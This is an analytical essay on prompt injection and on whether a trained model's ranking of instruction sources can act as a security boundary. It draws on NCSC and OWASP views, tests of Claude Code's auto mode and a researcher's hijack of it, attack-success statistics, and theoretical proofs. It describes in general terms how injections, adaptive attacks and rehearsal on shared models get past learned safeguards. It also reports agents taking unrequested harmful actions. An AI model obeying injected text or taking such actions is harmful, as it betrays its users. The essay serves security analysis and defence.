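OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging. The company's stated goal is an agent that people can trust as they would a highly competent colleague who understands security. Meanwhile, it advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access to them.

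### The view from security bodies

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns against a comparison between the two attacks that security engineers easily make. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into something like a web form, and a database runs part of that text as a command. Engineers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

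David C concludes that current language models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only predict the next token. His post describes training a model to prioritize instructions as one of several attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. Hardy could repair his confused compiler, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that engineers can reduce the risk and limit the damage but cannot remove the fault.

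The post therefore advises whoever owns the risk to assume that some will remain after every mitigation, and to distrust any product whose seller claims to stop injection altogether. It also advises declining some uses, because a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. It recommends conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s but which peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

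The NCSC post is a year old, and models have become much harder to hijack since. That weakens its conclusion less than one might expect, because David C already allowed that mitigations would make attacks rarer, and objected to relying on a model where one successful attack is unacceptable. David C is more tentative about whether injection can ever be eliminated, seeing a "good chance" that there will never be a proper fix.

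The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose lists of common flaws guide many software developers, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, took much the same view as the NCSC at a conference in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports him as saying that models still have no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content. He wanted defenders to focus on limiting what a hijacked agent can do. His talk was not a formal OWASP position, and he works for Pillar Security, a security vendor with an interest in the problem.

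Anthropic's engineers had reached a similar conclusion in May. They reported that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, and that the success rate rose to 5% or 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. They called these defenses strong but wrote that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective", and they looked to the environment where the agent runs for a hard boundary.

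### Claude Code's auto mode

Three months later, Anthropic gave a learned safeguard control over decisions it had previously left to users. Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran most commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Other detectors scan incoming text for injections and warn the agent. Because auto mode combines a learned classifier with the agent's own trained model, its record is evidence about learned safeguards in general, not about the instruction hierarchy alone.

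Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and became generally available in July. On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in.

Anthropic's staff made bold claims for Claude Code's auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as telling an audience the month before, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu added that the risks from injection and data theft were far lower than with an average human reviewer. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that they should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, reads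 untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

The main evidence about injection came from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks did work against GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 5.83% of the time in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and 19.03% of the time when Codex ran with full access.

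By the formula for tests with no successes, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate for each Claude model is about 0.4% if all 720 tries were independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios were. As in the tests of dots, the higher limit is safer to use. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. These attacks did not transfer to its successors, but the test did not measure how well an attacker who studied auto mode itself would do.

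The test also could show little about what the classifier adds, because the attacks rarely succeeded without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so nearly all the resistance came from the models' own training.

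The classifier did worse on a harder test, in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. Anthropic cautions that the miss rate should be lower in ordinary use because these attacks were designed to find failures, but an attacker would also be looking for failures.

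Optimists defend auto mode by comparing it with what it replaced. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about injection.

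Independent evidence came on August 26, when Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. He tried three variants five times each, and they got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes out of five. Five attempts per variant are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the results do show that a skilled attacker could get through repeatedly. Rehberger called them representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

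This doesn't contradict the score of zero in 720, because Rehberger designed his attacks for the system he was attacking. It also doesn't show that the instruction hierarchy failed. An update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) credits a reader with pointing out that Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website, so this was not a classic prompt injection. A model that ranked its sources perfectly might have been just as vulnerable. The wider set of learned safeguards failed, including a classifier that was supposed to stop harmful actions whatever had prompted them.

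Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed. According to his paraphrase, reported by The Next Web, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier behind it, not a security guarantee. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". By the practical test, Anthropic does not treat auto mode as a security boundary, because a researcher reported a crossing and the company did not accept it as a flaw it had to fix.

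The reply was consistent with Anthropic's formal statements. The August announcement acknowledged that auto mode relies on classification and "does not eliminate risk", and recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even auto mode's strictest rule, which forbids the classifier to approve data theft, works only if the classifier recognizes the theft. The claims to have mitigated every attack and defeated the lethal trifecta came from staff on stage and on social media. Anthropic could report a low failure rate and refuse to guarantee it without contradicting itself, but a developer who heard only the publicity could reasonably have decided that no other protection was necessary.

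Anthropic continued the rollout after Rehberger's result, announcing on October 22 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic warns in its security documentation for Claude Code that no system is completely immune to attack, and it directs users to turn on a separate sandbox if they want the operating system to restrict the agent's commands.

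## Does being probabilistic rule it out as a boundary?

A common objection to using a learned hierarchy as a security boundary is that a boundary has to hold every time. Anthropic describes the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode as best-effort, and OpenAI has said that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees challenging.

### The argument from repeated tries

The objection is that training only shifts probabilities, so some attacks will still work. Attackers will look for inputs that the model handles badly, and most of them can easily try again. A small failure rate in testing can therefore lead to an almost certain breach.

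Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". He was referring to detectors trained on past injections, which might catch 99% of new ones, but attackers will look for the other 1%. He argued that if websites had protected their databases from SQL injection with methods that failed 1% of the time, attackers would have broken in within moments.

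Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a failure rate p of 1%, 100 tries give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.05%, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections, 1,000 tries give a 39% chance. For small p, an attacker needs about 0.69/p tries for an even chance, which is 69 tries at 1% and 1,386 at 0.05%, or about 20 times as many. That increase could stop a person who types each attack by hand, but it is a minor obstacle to a program that writes the attacks.

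An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, pointed out that a 3.8% success rate lets a sizable number of attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. At that rate, sending one email to each of 1,000 people would hijack about 38 assistants.

In a later post, Willison (2025) rejected the common reply that no security fix works 100% of the time. He pointed to parameterized SQL queries, which stop SQL injection completely when applied correctly. If someone reports a mistake in how he applied them, he can correct it and be fully protected again. His example shows that some fixes are complete, but it doesn't show that a safeguard must be complete to be useful.

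### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, and real attacks rarely meet either condition. If an attacker keeps sending the same email to a model that always responds to it the same way, every try has the same result, and the chance of a breach stays at p.

The formula can be far off, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface show. VentureBeat reported that a single attack without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts practically 100% success long before the 200th try. The actual figure after 200 tries was 78.6%, a level the formula predicts attackers would pass after only eight.

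Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this kind of gap. They analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, it usually shrank much more slowly, because a small fraction of requests had extremely low success rates and held out long after the others. If pᵢ is the success rate for request i, the average chance of success after k tries is

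1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

which is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average p. For example, suppose that attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but 100 tries succeed in 43% of scenarios instead of 63%, and no number of tries gets past 50%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of targets still unbroken after N tries falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the model, the attack and how success is judged. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the number of unbroken targets. Using 100 tries per request, the team predicted success rates after 1,000 tries with an average error of about two percentage points. They also found that single-try scores can rank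 attacks wrongly. Of two methods used against GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, the one that did worse on the first try was ahead by the 15th.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law. The choice of curve matters to a defender extrapolating beyond the tries already tested. In Feng and colleagues' model, attacks eventually succeed against every target, whereas in the example above they never succeed against half. A test of 200 tries can't distinguish a scenario that never fails from one that fails once in a million tries, so nobody knows which kind made up the remaining fifth of the Opus 4.6 cases.

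These corrections help a deployment only if it is one of the hard targets, because an attacker who can choose among targets will concentrate on the easy ones.

An attacker who learns from earlier tries is more likely to succeed eventually. If the success rate changes from try to try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where pᵢ is the success rate on try i. A hypothetical attacker who starts at 0.05% and doubles that rate after every 100 tries has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries, compared with 22% for one who never improves.

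Experiments suggest that an attacker's ability to learn from earlier attempts matters a great deal. In one comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several defenses against an attacker that revised its strategy after each round of replies. Every defense that relied on the model failed, including an instruction hierarchy. The only defense that never failed was a program that scanned replies for the protected secret before delivering them. This is also just a test result, but an engineer can read the program's rule and work out what it would miss.

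In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against obeying emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that training has made injection much harder, but he still advised against any deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage. His caution makes sense because, even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would only put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 0.05%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

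### Accepted defenses that rely on chance

A safeguard can serve as a security boundary even if it has some chance of failing. Encryption does, although an attacker might guess the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so someone who tested a trillion keys per second for a billion years would have roughly a one in ten billion chance of finding the right one.

Other accepted defenses have much worse odds. Address randomization forces an attacker who exploits a bug to guess where parts of the program are in memory. With 16 bits of randomness, typical of older 32-bit systems, the attacker faces 65,536 possible positions. In memory tagging, the processor attaches a small number, or tag, to each block of memory and to each pointer a program uses to reach it. If the tags differ, the processor can stop the program. The chip designer Arm's version has 16 possible tags, so a pointer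 to the wrong block has about a one in 16 chance of matching.

| Safeguard | Chance that one try succeeds | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit encryption key | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Address randomization, 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | About 45,000 |
| Trained model, p = 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | 1,386 |
| Trained model, p = 1% | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| Memory tagging, 16 tags | 1 in 16 | 11 |

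For randomization and tagging, the last column assumes a fresh random draw before every try.

Memory tagging fails Willison's standard because it catches only about 94% of random mismatches. Engineers still value it, partly because an attacker's wrong guess can crash the program and alert its owner. An attacker who needs 11 tries for an even chance of success will probably trigger an alarm first. By contrast, a model that ignores an injected email may leave no sign of the attack.

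These precedents only partly support treating the learned hierarchy as a boundary. Encryption keys serve as boundaries, but Microsoft classifies address randomization as defense in depth, and engineers generally use memory tagging the same way.

The source of the uncertainty also differs. A key, a memory layout and a tag are secrets that the defender's system picks at random, so skill doesn't improve an attacker's odds unless the secret leaks or the mechanism has a flaw. A trained model has no such secret, and its failure rate of 0.05% is an average over the attacks that a tester chose. A more skilled attacker can find inputs that work far more often.

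Removing the randomness from a model's output would not solve this. A developer can run a model so that the same input always produces the same reply, but then an email that hijacks it once will hijack it every time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes that deterministic inference can still produce forbidden actions when an attacker changes the input. Ordinary deterministic programs with bugs also fail on some inputs. Being probabilistic is therefore the wrong objection, because it would rule out encryption but allow a deterministic model that an attacker can reliably hijack.

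A better argument, from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, is that security engineers need to be able to predict how the trusted parts of a system will behave. They can do this with deterministic checks or with probabilistic bounds that rest on hardness assumptions. For many cryptographic protocols, researchers have proved that an attacker who broke the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that they believe is infeasible. The belief may be wrong, but it is precise enough for other mathematicians to try to refute. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model. There is also no formal specification of which actions the model should allow after which inputs, so nobody can prove that it behaves correctly. The paper makes this point about models that write or enforce security policies, but it applies equally to a model that ranks its own instructions.

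### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that designers should leave the model out of the trusted computing base. They should assume nothing about its behavior or its resistance to manipulation, much as operating system designers assume nothing about the programs the system will run. A separate reference monitor then checks each action the model requests. If the email assistant tries to forward the inbox and the monitor blocks it, the system has worked as intended, even though the attack succeeded against the model.

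One reason for this design is that natural language is ambiguous. A model that decides what its instructions authorize has to interpret them, and its answer can change with the context. A written policy also requires interpretation, but only once, when someone turns the user's wishes into rules, and an attacker's email can't change the finished rules. Checking that the rules match those wishes is still an unsolved problem, according to the paper.

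Explicit rules are also easier to improve safely. If an administrator narrows the list of permitted actions and the monitor works correctly, everything that was forbidden before is still forbidden. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it will still resist the attacks it resisted before, although it doesn't necessarily make the model worse. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. Anthropic had to run the tests to establish this, and the results cover only the attacks the tests included.

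A safeguard can meet this standard without stopping every attack. Modern processors let an operating system mark memory as writable or executable but not both, so that data an attacker sends can't run as code. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program, which the rule wasn't meant to prevent. The rule dependably blocks injected code, and engineers know which attacks it leaves to other defenses. A learned hierarchy covers far more situations, including many its developers didn't anticipate, but nobody can say exactly where its protection ends.

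*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that defenses are probabilistic when they rely on a model to judge intent, and infers that deterministic controls should limit what the model can do. This inference is too quick because it also depends on the bound and specification being missing. If both were in place, a probabilistic defense might be good enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses in which a model separates instructions from data. This conjecture is a prediction from past failures, separate from attempts to prove a similar claim.

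### One model behind many deployments

Address randomization has an advantage beyond the odds in the table because each computer picks its own layout. An attacker who guesses right on one has to guess again on the next. Companies that build on the same language model, however, share its parameters, so an attack that works against one may work against many.

Suppose someone sends an email to a million assistants, and each has a 0.05% chance of obeying it. If the assistants fail independently, about 500 will obey. If they all respond alike, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the whole million will. The expected number of victims is 500 in both cases, but in the second, anyone with an account can improve the odds by testing emails on a private copy of the assistant and sending out only one that works. If the tests are independent, 1,000 of them give a 39% chance of finding such an email. Limiting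 the number of tries against each user wouldn't prevent this, because the failed emails are never sent to the victims.

Real deployments fall between these extremes because they differ in their developer instructions, tools and other safeguards. Most attackers succeeded against one Claude model on a graphical interface, but every attack on the same model failed in a coding environment. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* reports that jailbreaks can carry over even between different models, but the injections that Trajectory Labs optimized against Claude Opus 4.7 never worked on its successors in auto mode.

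Sharing a model also makes repairs faster. When OpenAI retrained the Atlas browser agent, every user got the new version, whereas a company with a thousand differently configured systems might have to fix each one. But the repair comes only after someone discovers the attack, and by then it may have worked in many places.

### The comparison with human staff

Companies already rely on fallible judgment when they let employees handle money and private records. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The company gives the worker rules but expects some customers to lie or make threats to get around them, so it uses deterministic systems to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the agent's position and building those.

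OpenAI made the comparison because the most effective real injections had come to resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into helping. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with a particular user request. Recognizing such an email is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI says its safety training defeats most of the data-theft attempts it knows of. For the rest, a separate mechanism checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it blocks the transmission or asks the user.

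OpenAI made an earlier version of the comparison in its December 2025 post about Atlas, where it likened injection to online scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. People can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

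The Decoder is right about responsibility, since a user can't retrain ChatGPT. But the technical origin of the weakness isn't a reason for companies to handle it differently, because a model and a human worker can both be misled, and no one can promise otherwise. The comparison is weaker when attacks are repeated or carried out at scale. A fraudster who calls a support desk 1,000 times will probably attract attention, and a lie that fools one worker may not fool the next. The fraudster also can't rehearse on an exact copy of the worker.

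Meta's AI support bot lacked the kind of limits that OpenAI describes, and hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts simply by asking it for access (Willison, 2026). Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the bot could skip the whole account recovery process. A gullible employee with the same power could have done the same damage. The comparison with staff is therefore a good argument for deploying fallible models within firm limits. It doesn't support treating the model as the boundary, because in OpenAI's own example the refund cap, not the model, limits the loss.

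### What a statistical boundary would need

A statistical safeguard could count as a boundary if its developer stated exactly what it must prevent and gave a limit on how often it fails. The limit would have to cover the worst input an attacker could find, not the average input in a test. It could rest on an unproven assumption, as in cryptography, if outsiders could examine that assumption and try to break it. A certificate, a mathematical proof covering every input in a defined set, could provide such a limit.

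The limit would also have to be low enough for the number of tries an attacker can make. To keep the chance of a breach below 1% over a million independent tries, p, the chance that a single try succeeds, must be below about one in 100 million. Confirming that by testing alone would take around 300 million independent attacks without a success. A developer could accept a higher p if failed tries set attackers back or were easy to detect, as they can be with memory tagging. That works only if attackers can't practice elsewhere, so each deployment would need its own secret that makes a rehearsed attack unreliable.

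Finally, the developer would need a way to restore the promised limit after someone broke it. Replacing a stolen encryption key does this, since knowledge of the old key is useless against the new one. Retraining a model against a successful attack doesn't restore the limit in this way, because whatever else the attacker learned about the model may still be useful.

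## Is perfect separation of instructions from data impossible in a language model?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures, but does not prove, that persistent attackers will always defeat a model that separates instructions from data. Other researchers have tried to prove something similar. If their proofs ruled out low failure rates as well as perfect separation, no developer could ever give the limit on failure rates that a statistical boundary needs.

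### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations, as today's language models do. Their theorem concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control. Let s be the trusted instructions and u the untrusted text, such as the stranger's email. Some of the model's outputs are decisions about what to allow, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. Let C(s, u) be the probabilities of those decisions. The model has semantic-faithful control if, for every s and any two untrusted texts u and u′ with the same meaning,

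C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

So the email assistant may respond to what an email means, but rewording or reformatting the email without changing its meaning must not affect the assistant's decisions.

The proof starts with the chance of misjudging where a piece of text came from. Suppose a detector sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Call the distributions of trusted and untrusted vectors P and Q. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector that answers "trusted" whenever the vector falls in some region A is right with probability ½(1 + P(A) − Q(A)). The best choice of region makes P(A) − Q(A) equal to TV, so the lowest possible error is

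½(1 − TV)

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. The error reaches zero only if the distributions don't overlap. An attacker can lower TV by choosing text that resembles trusted text. Pant and colleagues expect the error to approach 50% as attackers put in more effort, though they haven't proved this.

Next, the proof establishes that untrusted text influences the model's decisions. Attention draws on earlier tokens whatever their source, and an assistant that ignored an email couldn't summarize it. Finally, training covers a finite number of wordings, but the same meaning can be worded in practically endless ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no safeguard inside the shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

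### What the theorem leaves open

The vectors for instructions and user text certainly overlap when they enter the model's first layer, because a word like "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in later layers, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text. They argue that a model without overlap couldn't process user text in the same space as its instructions.

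Perfect separation is possible in principle. An application can make sure that only it can produce the real role markers, by converting any copy an attacker types into ordinary text. A model could then use the markers to set one coordinate of every later vector to 1 for trusted text and −1 for untrusted text. The total variation distance between the two kinds of text would be 1, and the error in telling them apart would be zero, even if they shared every other coordinate. Pant and colleagues measured the separation inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and concluded that the two kinds of text never fully separate. But their measure compares averages of many features, and two distributions can score as fairly close on it without overlapping.

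The step about finite training is too weak to prove the theorem. It infers that a model will fail on some new wording because correct behavior on other wordings doesn't guarantee correct behavior on that one. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply failure. A program tested on only ten lists may still sort every list correctly. Without the inference to failure, the argument shows something close to Anderson's 1972 point that a system's security remains unknown when tests find no flaw.

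The experiments don't fill the gap. Pant and colleagues tried five injections on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The injections changed the length and phrasing of the replies, but the team acknowledges that this does not strictly violate its property. The paper also cites published attacks that turned refusals into compliance. Those attacks show that some real models violate the property, but not that every possible model must.

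Semantic-faithful control is also a poor proxy for security. An assistant that forwarded the inbox whenever an email contained a request to do so, whatever its wording, would satisfy the property. An assistant whose chance of forwarding the inbox was one in a trillion for one wording and two in a trillion for another would violate it, even though a developer who needs a failure rate below one in 100 million could tolerate either rate.

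Pant and colleagues say they rule out only perfect prevention and that layered defenses remain worthwhile. No program can detect every possible computer virus either, but companies still find antivirus software useful. The theorem does not set a minimum failure rate for a well-trained model.

The theorem also exempts systems that separate trusted from untrusted text by construction. Pant and colleagues give the example of *ASIDE* (2025), a design that rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees before the first layer, so that the same word has a different vector as data than as an instruction. In tests on several families of open models, this lowered the success rates of direct and indirect injections without any safety training, but some injections still succeeded. A model can have unambiguous information about where text came from and still act on the text, so being exempt from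 the theorem is not enough to make a model secure.

Two other proofs from 2026 have similar limits. *The Defense Trilemma* considers wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. It proves that no wrapper can be continuous, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every unsafe prompt safe. A prompt exactly on the border of the safe region is the limit of a series of safe prompts. The wrapper leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave the border prompt unchanged too. The proof requires that prompts can vary by arbitrarily small steps, but real prompts are sequences of separate tokens. The paper uses continuous functions to bridge the gaps between real prompts, but the prompt that gets through may lie in one of those gaps, where no attacker can type it. The result also does not apply to a safeguard that rejects suspicious prompts instead of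 rewriting them.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents a theorem about a case closer to the learned hierarchy, models that learn to tell commands from data by content alone. For any such model, an attacker can write text that has a nonzero probability of being treated as a trusted instruction. That probability could be tiny, and the paper acknowledges that separation may succeed in practice. Deployed models also receive role labels, so the theorem applies to them only if they still judge the source of text by its content.

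### How models tell who is speaking

There is good evidence that style outweighs labels inside some language models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* took messages from 200 real conversations, relabeled them as tool output and gave them to four open models. Despite the new label, probes inside the models put the probability that the text was the user's at 76% to 88% on average, and the probability that it was tool output at no more than 20%.

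This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, injections succeeded 2% of the time when the request registered least strongly as the user's and 70% when it registered most strongly. To test whether style was the cause, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they rephrased injections that imitated a trusted role, removing the style but keeping the argument. The rate at which models complied with harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%.

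The paper concludes that models resist injections mainly by recognizing familiar attacks rather than by tracking where text came from. That would explain why the same model can do well on a static test and badly against an attacker who adapts. Each new kind of attack would also need its own training, and a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspect would treat the user's own upload requests the same way.

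These findings are about particular models, though. The four that the researchers probed have 20 to 120 billion parameters and are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Even in these models, the labels had some effect, raising the tool role's share in one from zero to about 9%. Better training or a different architecture might make the label dominate. The surrounding software would still have to apply the right label, and *When Context Gets Root* found that the software around six coding agents sometimes presented untrusted text to the model under a more trusted label.

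### Can some prompt bring out any behavior?

An older result suggests that training can never suppress a behavior safely unless it removes the behavior completely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, P₋, and a well behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model sees a prompt, and training can make it very small. A prompt x changes the weights, because it may be more typical of one component than of the other. After the prompt, the odds in favor of the bad component are

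α/(1 − α) × P₋(x)/P₊(x)

If each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by about e^β, then n such sentences multiply them by about e^(βn). With enough sentences, this factor is large enough to offset any α above zero, however small.

To measure behavior, Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Their theorem then guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

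(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The team estimated from experiments on Meta's Llama models that ln(1/α) could be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) = 18, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. This is true even though the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. Making that component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 to the result. If the theorem describes real models, a low rate of bad behavior in ordinary use provides little protection against an attacker.

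In the same framework, a developer message that encourages good behavior increases the length of prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the message's length, but doesn't remove the vulnerability. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, a standard message of this kind delayed the model's decline into bad behavior by about one sentence. The team couldn't extract the model's real bad component, so it used a copy of the model trained to behave badly instead.

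Wolf and colleagues say that, within their framework, the result applies to any behavior that has a finite probability. That claim depends heavily on the framework's assumptions. A model that ignores its prompt and gives a bad reply 1% of the time has a nonzero probability of behaving badly, but no prompt can raise that probability above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the model has no component that behaves badly every time. The theorem also assumes that the model treats everything in the prompt as evidence about which component it should imitate.

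A learned hierarchy is meant to break that second condition. If a model gave text under a tool label no weight as evidence about how to behave, a longer email would not move it toward the bad component. The findings on role confusion suggest that models don't discount untrusted text this completely. How much they do discount it is a question for experiments, and the theorem assumes an answer.

Later theoretical work started from different assumptions and reached different conclusions. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) derived a lower bound on the chance of a successful jailbreak and concluded that jailbreaks are unpreventable. They assumed that a model can still produce harmful replies after safety training. That assumption was well supported at the time, but it is close to what a defender would want to dispute. They also proposed a change to the training objective that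 made models safer on two benchmarks, so they didn't think their result made better training pointless.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues followed up the 2023 paper with *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024). They found that, under the conditions of their framework, a developer can guarantee good behavior by altering the model's internal representations while it runs, but this makes the model less helpful. Good behavior increases in proportion to the size of the alteration, while helpfulness falls with its square, so small alterations improve behavior the most relative to the helpfulness lost. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the more favorable assumption that training can make refusal a state the model almost never leaves. It defines a safe model as one whose chance of harmful output stays below a small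 ε for every input, and derives conditions for achieving this.

All of this work concerns harmful behavior in general, not the ranking of sources. Its results depend on assumptions about how models work, and those assumptions largely determine whether the conclusion is hopeful.

### When the reader can't check the facts

Suppose someone emails an assistant asking it to approve a travel refund and says that the head of the department has already agreed. Even if the email contains no hidden command and the sender's identity is certain, whether the assistant should approve the refund depends on whether the head of the department really agreed.

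*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) builds its argument on cases like this one, using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is proper to share information depends on the norms of the situation, including who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may be shared. The paper extends the theory from sharing information to taking actions. An attacker can misrepresent any of these facts to make a forbidden action look proper.

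Their proof compares two situations. In one, the department head agreed and the refund is proper. In the other, an attacker made the claim up. The assistant has checked everything it can, and what it sees is the same in both. Let p be its probability of approving the refund. Because it can't tell the situations apart, p must be the same in each:

Chance of approving the false request + chance of blocking the genuine one = p + (1 − p) = 1

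An assistant that approves only 10% of such requests will block 90% of the genuine ones. No assistant can keep both error rates below 50%.

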